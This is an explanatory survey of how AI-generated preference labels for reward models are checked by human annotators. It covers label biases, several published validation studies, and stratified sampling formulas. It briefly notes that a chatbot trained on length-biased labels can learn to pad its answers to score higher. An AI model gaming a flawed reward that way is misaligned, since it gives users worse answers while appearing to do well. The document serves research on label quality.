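# Human validation of AI-generated preference labels: sampling, annotator agreement and acceptance of rationales

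## AI-generated preference labels and why people check a sample of them

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers of language models collect large numbers of these labels to train chatbots to give answers that people like. Paid annotators supplied the labels at first, but language models now supply many of them, often with written reasons. The people who build a dataset may check only a few hundred labels by hand.

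A preference pair is one prompt with two candidate answers, A and B. An AI label is a model's judgment of which answer is better. The labelling model is the model that produces the label (many papers use "teacher" or "judge"). The rationale is the model's written reasons for its label.

### From a preference pair to a reward model

Kong, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe in *Omni-RRM* how they built Omni-Preference, a dataset of about 41,000 answer pairs on images, video and audio. For a question about a video clip, for example, two models each write an answer, labelled A or B. One model is larger and usually better, but the builders do not assume at this point that its answer is the better one. Two labelling models, GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI and Doubao-1.5-Pro from ByteDance, each receive the clip, the question and both answers. Each is told to imagine an ideal answer first, compare A and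 B on fluency, relevance, accuracy, reasoning and safety, score each from 0 to 10, and name a winner or a tie. In one example output, A gets 8 and B gets 6, on the grounds that B is repetitive and contains a minor factual error.

If both labelling models pick the same winner, the builders keep the pair and average the scores. They discard the pair if the models disagree or either one calls a tie. Automatic rules then remove duplicates, empty answers and verdicts that contradict their own scores. These steps removed between 10% and 29% of the pairs, depending on which models had written the answers.

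What remains is training material for a reward model. In its usual form this is a model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number for how good the answer is. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, give the standard training objective. Write $r_w$ for the score of the answer labelled better and $r_l$ for the score of the other. Training minimises, on average over all pairs,

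$$-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the reward model gives the labelled winner a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. A lead of two points brings the loss down to 0.13, while a deficit of two points costs 2.13. Training therefore pushes the labelled winner's score up and the loser's down, whoever supplied the label. A wrong label pushes just as hard in the wrong direction.

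The developer then uses the reward model to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Because the reward model also scores answers to prompts outside the labelled set, a bias in the labels can affect far more text than was labelled.

Omni-RRM, the reward model that Kong and colleagues trained on their dataset, writes out a verdict with reasons instead of just a number, so it also learns from the rationales. During training, an automatic rule rewards reasons that address all five criteria and contain comparative words such as "better" or "than". This kind of rule can't check whether the reasons are true of the video.

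### How models took over the labelling

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people supply the preference labels. According to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), the method dates from 2017 and typically uses tens of thousands of labels. Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, kept human labels for helpfulness but used a language model to label harmlessness. The model picked the better answer according to a principle from a short written list, the "constitution". They trained one reward model on both sets of labels. They wanted to supervise AI systems with less human labour and to change the aim of training without collecting new human labels each time. They also warned that more automation could obscure how decisions are made.

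Because Bai and colleagues mixed AI and human labels, their work left open how the two compare. Lee and colleagues, at Google, tested this in 2023. They asked a PaLM 2 model which of two answers was better and read off the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2" as its next word, which gives a graded label such as 0.6 to 0.4. They then trained one set of chatbots on these labels and another on human labels. People preferred summaries from the chatbots trained on AI labels to those from a baseline 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the chatbots trained on human labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the harmlessness test, 88% of answers from the chatbots trained on AI labels were harmless, compared with 76% from those trained on human labels.

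The labels themselves were less impressive. With the best instructions, they matched the human label in 78% of the summary pairs, and that test included only pairs on which the human annotator had been highly confident. For helpfulness and harmlessness, the best figures were 69% and 72%. Lee and colleagues also trained two chatbots that differed only in how well their AI labels matched human ones, and people preferred the one whose labels matched better. This is some evidence that label quality affects the finished system, though, as they point out, it is a single comparison.

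Cost was the most obvious reason to switch to AI labels. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) puts a human comparison at about three minutes, or $0.75 at $15 an hour, and an AI comparison at about $0.05. Lee and colleagues likewise estimated AI labelling to be more than ten times cheaper. Datasets have grown a great deal since those estimates, both from 2023. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million pairs and kept 26 million after curation. At three minutes a pair, labelling all 40 million by hand would take two million hours. Even the 41,000 pairs in Omni-Preference would take one annotator about a year.

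Kong and colleagues also used automatic labelling to cover images, video and audio with the same five criteria. They point out that most earlier reward models dealt with images or video, that audio lacked widely used preference data, and that manual annotation is slow to adapt to new domains.

### Known faults of AI labels

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats the AI label as a stand-in for the probability that a person would prefer one answer to the other. This raises the questions of how closely the label matches that probability and how its bias affects the model trained on it. Researchers have found several ways in which the label fails to match.

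Position bias, a preference for whichever answer comes first (or second) in the prompt, is the easiest bias to demonstrate. Lee and colleagues showed each pair to the labelling model in both orders and counted how often it chose the same position both times. The largest PaLM 2 model did so for 18% of pairs and the smallest for 56%. In those cases, the largest model nearly always chose the first answer, while the two smaller models nearly always chose the second. These models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. However, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DT2IT-MRM*, still list position bias among the faults of labels from commercial models. The common remedy is to ask in both orders and average the results.

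Length bias, also known as verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers even when quality is equal. A chatbot trained on such labels can learn to pad its answers. Style bias is broader. Zhang and colleagues observe that a reward model may learn to recognise how stronger models write, instead of whether their answers are correct, when most of the winning answers in a dataset come from those models. Omni-Preference looks exposed to this, since each of its pairs sets a stronger model against a weaker one and the labelling models chose the stronger model's answer in most cases. The effect on reward models can be large. Liu and colleagues report that one 70-billion-parameter reward model fell from 92% correct in the easiest condition of RM-Bench, a test that varies the style of the better and the worse answer, to 54% in the hardest, where guessing would give 50%.

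Another weakness is that the labelling model often has no reference answer to check against. Zhang and colleagues argue that if the model cannot answer the question itself, its assessment of other answers is unreliable. The instruction in Omni-Preference to imagine an ideal answer does not solve this problem, because the same model produces both the imagined answer and the verdict. Zhang and colleagues instead give their labelling model a known correct answer, which helps wherever one exists.

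These faults are not spread evenly across a dataset. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports AI labels that agreed strongly with people on some categories of prompt and had notable deficiencies on others, so one overall figure can hide categories where the labels are poor.

A second AI model can be used to look for such faults, though position bias doesn't require one, since reversing the order of the answers exposes it. Length and style biases are harder to detect. A longer answer is sometimes better, so a preference for long answers is a bias only to the extent that it exceeds people's own preference, which can only be learned by asking them. When two models disagree, the pair is doubtful, but the disagreement doesn't show which model is right. Models that have learned from much the same text may also agree because they make the same mistake. Kong and colleagues kept only pairs on which both labelling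 models agreed, yet the AI label differed from the human verdict in 17% of the pairs they later checked.

Liu and colleagues took a reward model trained on a small starting set and added new preference pairs, filtered in different ways. Filtering by a group of language models that voted on each pair raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which they say may be noise. Filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points. They suggest that the language models they used may have been too weak and that newer ones might do better. The human annotators worked with search engines, AI assistants and detailed guidelines. In a separate comparison, annotators with all these aids produced a gain of 3.2 points, against 0.4 for those who saw only the conversation and the two answers.

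Zhang and colleagues cleaned existing datasets using only models, and their reward model scored 80.5% across three benchmarks, which they reported as a record at the time. One of the three, VL-RewardBench, measures how often a model's verdicts match human preferences. Models can therefore do much of the cleaning, but checking whether it had worked still required human judgements.

### The validation study in outline

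A validation study obtains those judgements for a small sample of the data. The builders often draw a fixed number of pairs from each medium or level of difficulty, and several annotators judge each pair independently. The verdict most of them give, called the majority label, serves as the human reference. Kong and colleagues, for instance, used 300 pairs and four annotators. Such studies usually report three numbers.

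Accuracy is the share of checked pairs whose AI label matches the annotators' majority label. A pair counts the same whether its four annotators were unanimous or split three to one.

Fleiss' kappa measures how much three or more annotators agree beyond what chance would produce, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The calculation doesn't use the AI labels, so a high kappa is not evidence that they are right. It indicates whether the annotators were consistent enough for their majority label to be worth comparing with the AI label.

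The rationale acceptance rate is the share of rationales that a stated number of annotators, such as three out of four, judged acceptable. "Acceptable" usually means roughly that the rationale is coherent, faithful to the image or recording, and consistent with the verdict.

Checking preference labels would be simpler if there were an answer key, as there often is for maths problems and code. The builder can compare a maths answer with the known solution or run a program against tests, but Liu and colleagues note that simple rules like these often cannot capture complex human preferences. People's opinions are the only standard for deciding which of two summaries keeps the right details, or which of two replies to a grieving person is kinder, and those opinions differ. In the summary dataset that Lee and colleagues used, annotators agreed only about 73–77% of the time.

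The majority label is therefore a count of opinions, and an AI label can differ from it for several reasons. The labelling model may have made a mistake. The choice may be a matter of taste on which annotators split three to one, with the AI label matching the minority view. Or the two answers may differ on a plain fact, such as what someone in a video picked up, that the model caught and most annotators missed. Accuracy counts all of these as AI errors, and the percentage alone doesn't distinguish them.

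## Published validation studies across modalities and levels of difficulty

Accuracy in validation studies of preference labels ranges from 60% to 97%. Label quality probably explains only part of that range, since accuracy also depends on which pairs the dataset builders picked, how they made them, and what they asked the annotators. Kong and colleagues' check of Omni-Preference is a good place to start because it covers three media and reports accuracy, kappa and rationale acceptance for each.

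### The Omni-Preference study

Kong and colleagues drew 300 pairs of candidate answers at random: 100 about images, 100 about videos and 100 about sound recordings, with roughly equal numbers of hard and easy pairs in each group. All the answers are short texts, so the annotators compared two pieces of writing about an image or a recording.

"Hard" has a precise meaning here. It depends on the score margin, the gap between the two answers' scores after averaging over the labelling models,

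$$\Delta = |s_A - s_B|$$

and a pair is hard if $\Delta < 2$. Suppose both labelling models give A a 7 and B a 6. The margin is 1, so the pair is hard. If one of the models had put A three points ahead instead, the margin would be 2 and the pair would be easy. The definition therefore measures how far apart the models placed the two answers. It doesn't measure how difficult people find the choice.

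By this definition, 11,600 of the 41,000 pairs in the dataset (28%) are hard, compared with about half of the validation sample. If labels on hard pairs are less accurate, the sample understates the accuracy of the full dataset, which the builders could correct by reweighting the groups. However, the annotators never saw the closest cases the pipeline produced, because the builders had already discarded pairs with conflicting or tied verdicts.

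Four annotators with graduate-level experience in multimodal reasoning reviewed each pair independently. They compared the AI label with their own preference (A, B or equal) and accepted or rejected the rationale. A tied preference vote made the human verdict "equal", and a rationale passed if at least three annotators accepted it.

| Measure | Images | Video | Audio | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
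| Accuracy | 82% | 82% | 85% | 83% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Rationales accepted | 76% | 79% | 80% | 79% |

The AI label matched the human verdict on 249 pairs and differed on 51. Audio's lead over the other two media is three pairs, well within sampling error. The 79% in the last row should be 78.3%, since the figures for the three media add up to 235 accepted rationales out of 300. Rounding can't account for the difference, because each medium has exactly 100 rationales.

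The kappa of 0.81 suggests that most of the 51 mismatches aren't matters of taste. Here it means that two annotators gave the same verdict roughly nine times in ten, so people agreed with each other more often than the AI label agreed with their majority. Some mismatches may have occurred because the pipeline samples 32 frames from each video, and a brief action can fall between two frames.

The published figure counts every human tie as an AI error, because the retained AI labels are always A or B while the human verdict can be "equal". Kong and colleagues don't say how many ties there were. If 17 of the 51 mismatches were ties, for example, the AI labels would be right on 249 of the 283 pairs for which people had a preference, or 88%. Counting ties as errors is defensible, since a label on a tied pair trains the reward model to score two answers differently when people judged them equal.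 But that error is less serious than labelling the worse answer as better, and the published figure doesn't separate the two.

A more serious gap is that the study has no separate results for easy and hard pairs, even though the builders divided the sample by difficulty. An overall accuracy of 83% could mean 85% on easy pairs and 81% on hard ones, or it could mean 95% and 71%. In the second case, more than 3,000 of the hard labels in the dataset would be wrong.

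Indirect evidence in the same paper suggests an appreciable gap between easy and hard pairs. Kong and colleagues tested reward models on public benchmarks and split the test pairs into easy and hard by score margin, this time counting a margin of exactly 2 as hard. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the general model from which they trained their larger reward model, chose the preferred answer in 76% of easy audio pairs and 56% of hard ones. On the image pairs of VL-RewardBench, it scored 70% and 57%. Training narrowed both gaps without closing them. The finished reward model scored 78% and 61% on audio, and 78% and 71% on images. Different models labelled the dataset, but it would be surprising if they did equally well on both halves of the 300 pairs.

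It is also unclear whether the annotators judged blind. Kong and colleagues describe the preference task as deciding whether the human preference "matches the reconciled label", which could mean that each annotator chose a winner first or that each saw the label and then agreed or disagreed with it. The rationale task required them to read an argument for one of the answers. If they read it before choosing, it may have biased all four towards the AI label, which would raise both accuracy and kappa. The paper gives no confidence intervals for the three numbers.

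The published discard rates imply that the pipeline's filter removed between 8,000 and 11,000 pairs. People quickly reviewed a random 5% of the discarded pairs on which the two models had conflicted. Kong and colleagues report that the conflicts mostly involved hallucinated, malformed or rubric-inconsistent outputs, but they give no counts, so it is unclear how many of the discarded pairs were defective and how many were just close in quality.

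The filter is important for interpreting the 83%. GPT-4o-mini, one of the two labelling models, picks the preferred answer in only 58% to 62% of pairs when it judges alone on three benchmarks of image and audio preferences. The Omni-Preference labels come from two models, cover different pairs, and were kept only where both models agreed. Any of these differences could explain the improvement, and it isn't possible to tell from the study how much each contributed.

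### Answers with deliberate flaws

Some dataset builders start from a good answer and have a model write worse versions of it, so they know the intended winner in advance without asking a model to compare answers. A validation study then tests whether people can tell that those versions are worse.

In *VideoJudge*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rate answers to questions about videos. For the training data, they gave an existing reference answer the top rating of 5 and had a generator model write four others, aimed at ratings of 4, 3, 2 and 1. An evaluator model then rated each new answer. If the rating missed its target, the generator tried again using the evaluator's comments. Any two of the five answers can form a preference pair, with the higher-rated one as the preferred answer.

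The two models disagreed most about ratings 2 and 3, even after the rewriting, so Waheed and colleagues checked only pairs with one answer rated 2 and the other rated 3. Two annotators each judged 250 of these pairs. They saw the video, a detailed description of it, the question and both answers. They agreed with each other on 94.8% of the pairs, with a Cohen's kappa (the two-annotator counterpart of Fleiss' kappa) of about 0.9. Each picked the intended winner more than 92% of the time.

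Both annotators chose the intended loser in 4.4% of pairs (11 pairs) and they split in 5.2% (13 pairs), which leaves 226 pairs on which both chose the intended winner. The same votes give different accuracies for the labels depending on how splits are scored. The accuracy is 90% if a split counts as an error, as it does in the Omni-Preference study. It is 93% if one averages the two annotators' individual scores, and 95% if one leaves out the split pairs.

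Islam and Song (2026), in *PlaylistEval*, applied the idea to much longer material. They collected about 100 hours of YouTube video in each of seven subject areas and had Gemini-3-Flash write questions that require combining two separate segments. For each question, the model also wrote a correct answer and four versions with visual errors of increasing severity, such as a wrong colour, gesture or on-screen graphic. They rejected a set if two other models both ranked the five answers correctly from the text alone. Another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, had to recover the order of the four flawed answers when given the video.

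The last filter selected for difficulty. Two fairly weak open models judged every candidate pair, and a pair stayed only if at least one of them got it wrong. This left a benchmark of 630 pairs, and Islam and Song had people check 152 of them.

Three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judged each pair. They had to choose A or B, with no ties allowed, and explain their choice in at least 20 words. Hidden test questions with obvious answers screened out careless workers. The intended winner received 93.0% of the individual ratings, the figure Islam and Song report as human agreement. The majority chose the intended winner in 147 of the 152 pairs (97%), which is more comparable to the 83% for Omni-Preference. Chance-corrected agreement among the workers (alpha) was 0.781.

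Qwen-3.7-Plus picked out the key moments for each part of the question and each sentence of the answers, so the workers didn't have to search through 100 hours of video. The interface also underlined the places where the two answers differed. This sensibly saved effort, but the same model had already approved the order of the answers when the pairs were made. If it missed a moment then, it could easily miss it again when choosing what to show the workers. The study therefore shows that people agree with the labels once a model has pointed them to the evidence. People who watched the full segments might have overturned a few more labels.

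Even with this help, the workers typically needed 7 to 11 minutes per task, and each pair cost about $4.70 to check, compared with about $0.50 for the automatic checks. The cost partly explains why Islam and Song checked only 152 of the 630 pairs.

### Pairs taken from ordinary model output

When both answers are ordinary model output, there may be no planted flaw, so the label depends on judgement. *VA-Judger* (Huang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for video generators that also produce sound. Each pair consists of two clips generated from the same text prompt, and a judge has to weigh the picture, the sound, their synchronisation and the match with the prompt.

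They classed pairs as easy or hard according to which generators made the clips. The 4,390 easy pairs each contain clips from two different generators, one of which had done much better in early tests. In the 9,146 hard pairs, both clips come from the same generator, run with different random seeds. These clips tend to be about equally good overall, so the choice depends on small defects.

To decide which pairs people should label and which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro should label, Huang, Tu and colleagues compared the model's judgments with people's in two pilot studies of 200 pairs each. In one, which they cite to justify using Gemini on the easy pairs, the model agreed with people 80% of the time. In the other, on hard pairs, it agreed with them 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The 20-point difference is too large to attribute to chance.

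How bad 60% is depends on how often people agree with each other about these clips, and the paper reports neither that figure nor the number of annotators. If two people would agree on 95% of the hard pairs, Gemini is missing things that are obvious to people. If they would agree on only 65%, Gemini does nearly as well as a second person would.

In the same paper, VA-Judger, a reward model the team later trained on human labels, matched people on 76% of 400 easy pairs but only 66% of 250 hard ones. This result is compatible with both readings: the model may still be poor at close comparisons, or the human labels on those pairs may be too inconsistent for any model to predict.

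*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares automatic preference labels with human judgments on Chinese legal questions, which range from reciting statutes to drafting indictments. About 30 language models answered the questions. Legal annotators wrote a rubric for each question based on a reference answer, and fixed rules or a commercial language model scored the answers against it. In each pair, the winner had to score at least 10% higher than the loser and rank in the top half of all answers. A human annotator then checked every pair against the rubric. The benchmark contains only the 1,331 pairs on which the annotator agreed with the automatic verdict.

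Huang, Zhou and colleagues ran what they call a double-blind check on 5% of the pairs. People agreed with the automatic verdict 79.9% of the time and with each other 79.2% of the time. On this evidence, the automatic labels are about as good as a second annotator's, which makes 79.9% a better result than it first appears. However, the people and the scoring model applied the same written criteria, so if those criteria omit something that matters to lawyers, both may overlook it.

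In this study, excluding ties raised agreement between people and the automatic verdict from 79.9% to 86.1%, and agreement among people from 79.2% to 83.9%. An increase as large as the first would take Omni-Preference from 83% to almost 90%, but there is no way to know whether ties were equally common there.

The results by type of task are harder to use because the number of checks behind each figure is unclear. Annotators agreed with each other 65% of the time on legal analysis and 96% on legal writing, although one would expect more disagreement about a drafted document. A 5% sample of the benchmark's 124 writing pairs would be about six pairs, but an agreement rate of 96.15% requires at least 26 judgements. The sample may have included pairs that the human check later removed, or several people may have judged each pair.

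### Why the results do not form a ranking

| Study | Pairs checked | Question for the annotators | Annotators | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues | 300 image, video and audio pairs, about half with a score margin under 2 | Is A better, is B better, or are they equal? | Four per pair, with graduate-level experience | Label matches the majority on 83% |
| Waheed and colleagues | 250 video pairs with intended ratings of 2 and 3 | Which answer is better? | Two | Each annotator matches the label on over 92% |
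| Islam and Song | 152 long-video pairs that at least one of two weak models got wrong | Which answer is better? (no ties) | Three crowd workers per pair | 93.0% of ratings match the label; majority upholds 147 pairs |
| Huang, Tu and colleagues | 200 pairs of clips from the same generator | Which clip is better? | Number not given | Gemini matches people on 60% |
| Huang, Zhou and colleagues | 5% of legal pairs | Which answer better meets the rubric? (ties possible) | Number not given | People match the automatic label on 79.9%, or 86.1% without ties |

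This table does not show that the labels in VideoJudge are better than those in Omni-Preference, or that Gemini 3.1 Pro is a worse judge than GPT-4o-mini and Doubao.

The main reason is that the labels have different origins. In VideoJudge and PlaylistEval, the label records which answer a model set out to make worse. The model had the good answer in front of it and only had to introduce an error. In the VA-Judger pilots, Gemini saw two finished clips and had to find out for itself which was better, a much harder job. PlaylistEval allows a rough comparison of the two on similar material. People agreed with the built-in label in 93.0% of ratings on the checked pairs, while the best of 17 models that Islam and Song tested as judges picked the intended winner in 75.4% of all 630 pairs. Had they labelled the pairs by asking that model, about a quarter of the labels would have gone against the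 intended order. (The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, which worked from frames sampled out of the whole 100 hours and often never received the decisive moment.)

High agreement on planted errors is also weak evidence of agreement on ordinary chatbot answers, where mistakes include weak reasoning, misplaced emphasis and answering a slightly different question. A reward model trained only on answers with a wrong colour or gesture may not learn to recognise these mistakes, even if its training labels are accurate.

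Studies also define "hard" differently, which causes confusion. Kong and colleagues call a pair hard when two models gave the answers similar scores, Huang, Tu and colleagues when the clips came from the same generator, and Islam and Song when a weak model chose wrongly. Waheed and colleagues used the region where a generator and an evaluator disagreed most. A pair that is hard by one definition may be easy by another. For example, two runs of the same video generator might produce one good clip and one with garbled speech. That pair would count as hard in the VA-Judger data, even though any listener could choose between the clips.

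Filtering adds to the problem, because each team removed different pairs before annotators saw the sample. Omni-Preference contains only pairs on which two models agreed, and LegalRewardBench requires a clear gap in scores. Both rules remove close calls, so they should raise the accuracy found in later checks. PlaylistEval's last filter makes the set harder for models by removing the pairs that both weak models got right. The hard VA-Judger pairs are close to unfiltered, and their 60% is low partly because they still include the difficult cases.

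Finally, the studies gave annotators different help and options. Annotators had a rubric for the legal pairs and a model's selection of key moments for PlaylistEval. Omni-Preference allowed "equal" as a verdict, whereas PlaylistEval forced a choice. Forcing a choice removes mismatches caused by "equal" verdicts, but annotators who see no difference must then guess, and about half of those guesses will match the label by chance.

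### What the studies suggest about difficulty and medium

Comparisons within a single study avoid most of these problems, and they consistently show that models match the preferred answer less often when the two answers are close. Gemini's agreement with people fell from 80% to 60% between the two VA-Judger pilots. In Kong and colleagues' benchmark tests, accuracy was lower on pairs with small score margins, both before and after training. Islam and Song found that the accuracy of their two weak models rose steadily with the gap between the intended ratings.

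Pairs that are hard for models are not necessarily hard for people. The VideoJudge annotators agreed with each other on about 95% of the pairs that gave the models the most trouble. In PlaylistEval, the builders chose a set of pairs because weak models failed on them, and people upheld almost all of the labels. In one published example, both weak models preferred the worse answer, while all three annotators chose the intended winner. These pairs depend on a visible fact that a person can check by looking at the right moment of the video.

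Two clips from the same generator may be hard to compare for a different reason. If one has slightly better sound and the other slightly better movement, people may reasonably disagree about which matters more, and looking more closely won't settle it.

A small score margin can arise because the labelling model missed the detail that decides the pair, or because the two answers are about equally good. In the first case, a careful annotator can correct the label. In the second, the pair might be better recorded as a tie or left out. Accuracy on hard pairs would not distinguish these cases by itself, but accuracy together with kappa for the same pairs would help. Low accuracy with high kappa would mean that annotators agree on a difference that the model missed. If both were low, the pairs would probably be matters of taste. Kong and colleagues had the votes needed to calculate both measures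 for each of their three media.

The evidence on medium is much thinner. Audio labels had the highest accuracy in the Omni-Preference study, although the scarcity of preference data for audio might suggest they would be the least reliable. The lead was small, and heavier filtering could also explain it. The pipeline discarded 21% to 29% of audio pairs, depending on which models had written the answers, compared with 19% of video pairs and 10% to 17% of image pairs. The stronger generator was assumed to write the better answer, but the labelling models preferred the weaker generator's answer in 18% to 32% of audio cases, compared with 2% to 17% of image cases. Audio may well have been the hardest medium to label before the filter removed the doubtful pairs.

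Comparing results across studies doesn't isolate the effect of the medium, because tasks within the same medium differ. The "video" answers being compared are short written answers about a clip in Omni-Preference, written answers of several paragraphs about two segments of a very long collection in PlaylistEval, and the clips themselves in VA-Judger. The gap between 83% in one study and 60% in another could come from the medium, the closeness of the pairs or the labelling model. In the VA-Judger pilots, easy and hard pairs within one medium differed by about 20 points, far more than any difference between media that these studies have measured.

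### What the builders did with the results

Huang, Tu and colleagues responded most extensively. They accepted Gemini's labels for the 4,390 easy pairs, although at 80% agreement nearly 900 of those labels would differ from a person's choice. They could accept this because they used the easy pairs mainly to teach the reward model the format of a judgement and the most obvious differences in quality. For the hard pairs, 60% agreement was too low, so people labelled all 9,146 and marked which aspects of the clips, such as sound quality or the match with the prompt, had decided each choice.

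The team still used Gemini to write rationales with scores for the hard pairs, because the reward model was to learn from written reasons as well as verdicts. They kept a rationale only if its verdict matched the human choice, its format was correct, and the winning clip scored higher on every aspect that the annotator had marked. Only 4,436 rationales passed, fewer than half the number of pairs. For the final stage of training, the team used nearly all the human labels, rewarding the model for choosing the same clip as the annotator and for scoring the marked aspects in the same direction.

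People labelled about two thirds of the roughly 13,500 training pairs. The pilots required only 400 human comparisons, and the team used them to determine where the other 9,146 were needed.

The remaining teams used their checks mainly to select or defend their data. Waheed and colleagues kept the pairs on which both annotators agreed, a little over 200, as a test set for close comparisons. They left their training set of 103,825 model-generated pairs unchanged. In the legal benchmark, the human annotator could veto any pair. Keeping only agreed pairs gives a cleaner test set, but it also favours models similar to the one that produced the labels, because it removes the cases that model got wrong. A reward model that makes the same mistakes could score well on such a test.

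Islam and Song used the 93.0% as the human level for comparison with models. Kong and colleagues took their 83% as support for the filtering and trained on the full dataset. The reward model improved on its starting point, so the labels carried useful information. It is difficult to say whether it would have improved further if people had relabelled the 11,600 hard pairs, because the one study that could have shown how accurate those labels were gives only the combined figure.

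## Choosing which pairs people check, and how many

Checking 300 pairs supports a claim about 41,000 labels only if the dataset's builders drew the 300 from those 41,000 by a known random rule. That rule determines which labels the resulting percentage describes and how far it could be off by chance.

### The population behind the percentage

The population of a validation study is the set of pairs that could have been sampled. For preference data, this may be every pair the pipeline generated or only the pairs that passed filtering. Kong and colleagues sampled after filtering, which had removed 10% to 29% of the pairs, depending on the source, so the 83% accuracy they report applies only to the pairs that remained.

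The retained pairs are the right population to sample for someone who wants to train on the finished dataset, but not for someone who plans to run the same labelling models on new pairs without the filter. Suppose a pipeline generates 51,000 pairs and discards 10,000. If 87% of the labels on the retained pairs are right, but a labelling model would have been right on only 55% of the discarded ones, its accuracy on all the generated pairs is about 81%.

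Researchers can also narrow the population after sampling by dropping awkward items. In *Autoregressive Mosaics* (Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke, 2026), language models drew small pictures by writing code, and two vision-language models scored the results. Two people then compared 350 pairs of pictures. The published accuracy of the AI judges covers only pairs where both people chose the same picture and the judge gave the two pictures different scores. One judge matched the human choice on 61 of 74 such pairs (82%) and the other on 46 of 60 (77%). Against single annotators, whether or not the two people agreed, the figures were 75% and 71%. The 82% therefore applies only to the clearer pairs, which were about a fifth of the sample.

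Dropping a few items does much less damage. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) studied how AI agents, models that act through tools such as email or a file system, behave in risky situations. A panel of language models labelled the agents' reasoning and actions, and people checked a sample of 251 items. The team removed eight of these because the situation was ambiguous or more than one label was defensible. The accuracy figures therefore apply to items with a single defensible label, which make up nearly all of the sample.

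### Stratified sampling and reweighting

In a simple random sample, every pair has the same chance of selection. Hard pairs, those with a small score margin, make up 28% of Omni-Preference, so a random sample of 300 would contain about 85 of them. In a stratified sample, the builders divide the pairs into groups that don't overlap, called strata, and draw a chosen number at random from each. Kong and colleagues stratified by medium and difficulty, and about half of the pairs in their sample were hard.

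Taking extra hard pairs does no harm if the builders correct for it afterwards. The paper gives no accuracy by difficulty, so assume for illustration that the AI labels are right on 74% of hard pairs and 92% of easy ones. A sample split evenly between the two then gives 83%, the published figure. The dataset contains far more easy pairs than hard ones, so its accuracy is higher:

$$0.283 \times 74\% + 0.717 \times 92\% = 86.9\%$$

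On these assumptions, the unweighted figure overstates the number of wrong labels in the dataset by about 1,600.

The general formula weights each stratum by its share of the population. If stratum $h$ contains $N_h$ of the $N$ pairs, and $\hat p_h$ is the accuracy among the $n_h$ pairs checked in it, the estimate for the whole dataset is

$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h, \qquad W_h = \frac{N_h}{N}$$

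and its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}$$

where $p_h$ is the true accuracy in the stratum. In practice one plugs in the observed accuracy. The square root of the variance is the standard error, and in about 95% of samples the estimate lies within two standard errors of the truth. (The formula ignores a small correction for having checked part of a finite dataset, which is negligible for 300 pairs out of 41,000.)

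The same reweighting applies to the three media, because Omni-Preference contains 17,000 image pairs, 12,200 video pairs and 11,800 audio pairs, but the sample took 100 of each. The three accuracies are so close that weighting them by size gives 82.9% instead of 83.0%. Reweighting changes the result only when strata differ both in accuracy and in the share of pairs sampled.

### Dividing 300 checks between the strata

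A builder who can afford 300 checks has several ways to divide them. Proportional allocation gives each stratum its share of the population, and balanced allocation gives each the same number. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, minimises the variance of the overall estimate by setting

$$n_h \propto W_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$$

This assigns more checks to large strata and to strata where the labels are right about half the time, because a given number of checks estimates accuracy least precisely there. The accuracies assumed above give the following results (standard errors in percentage points).

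| Allocation | Hard / easy pairs | Standard error, whole dataset | Standard error, hard pairs | Standard error, easy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 85 / 215 | 1.95 | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| Proportional | 85 / 215 | 1.89 | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| Balanced | 150 / 150 | 1.88 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Neyman | 117 / 183 | 1.84 | 4.1 | 2.0 |

The choice of allocation makes almost no difference to the estimate for the whole dataset, since the best allocation lowers the standard error by only about a tenth of a point. The balanced sample gives a noticeably more precise estimate for the hard pairs, where the accuracy is most in doubt. So the main reason to stratify in a case like this is to get a usable estimate for each stratum.

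Stratifying improves the overall estimate more when the strata separate right labels from wrong ones more sharply. If the labels were right on 60% of hard pairs and 99% of easy ones, the standard error would be 1.9 points with a simple random sample and 1.2 with a Neyman sample. A simple random sample would need about 720 pairs to match that precision. But Neyman allocation requires knowing the accuracy in each stratum in advance, so builders have to guess it or estimate it from a small pilot. A bad guess can leave a stratum with too few checks.

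Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues measured the savings on real data in *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*. They used three collections of documents that people had already rated for relevance, and had three open models rate how well the same documents answered search queries, on a scale of three or four grades. Then they simulated a human check that adds one rating at a time, spread across the strata in proportion to their size, and stops once the 95% margin of error is at most 0.05.

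Simple random sampling needed between 451 and 1,534 human judgements to estimate the average gap between AI and human ratings. Stratifying by the grade the model assigned cut this by 12% to 76%. In the best case, stratifying by both the grade and the model's probability for it cut the number from 824 to 115, or by 86%. Stratifying by grade helped because the models made many more mistakes on some grades than on others. The grade predicted errors better than any of the measures of model confidence did, for all three models and in all three collections.

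Stratifying sometimes increased the number of judgements needed. When Merlo and colleagues estimated Cohen's kappa instead of the average gap, one model on one collection needed 3,025 judgements with two strata but only 1,298 with simple random sampling. The models had marked more than 85% of the documents in that collection as irrelevant, so nearly everything fell into one stratum, while the formula for kappa requires a fair number of checks in every stratum. Adding more strata didn't always reduce the number either. For another model, five strata needed 818 judgements and seven needed 879.

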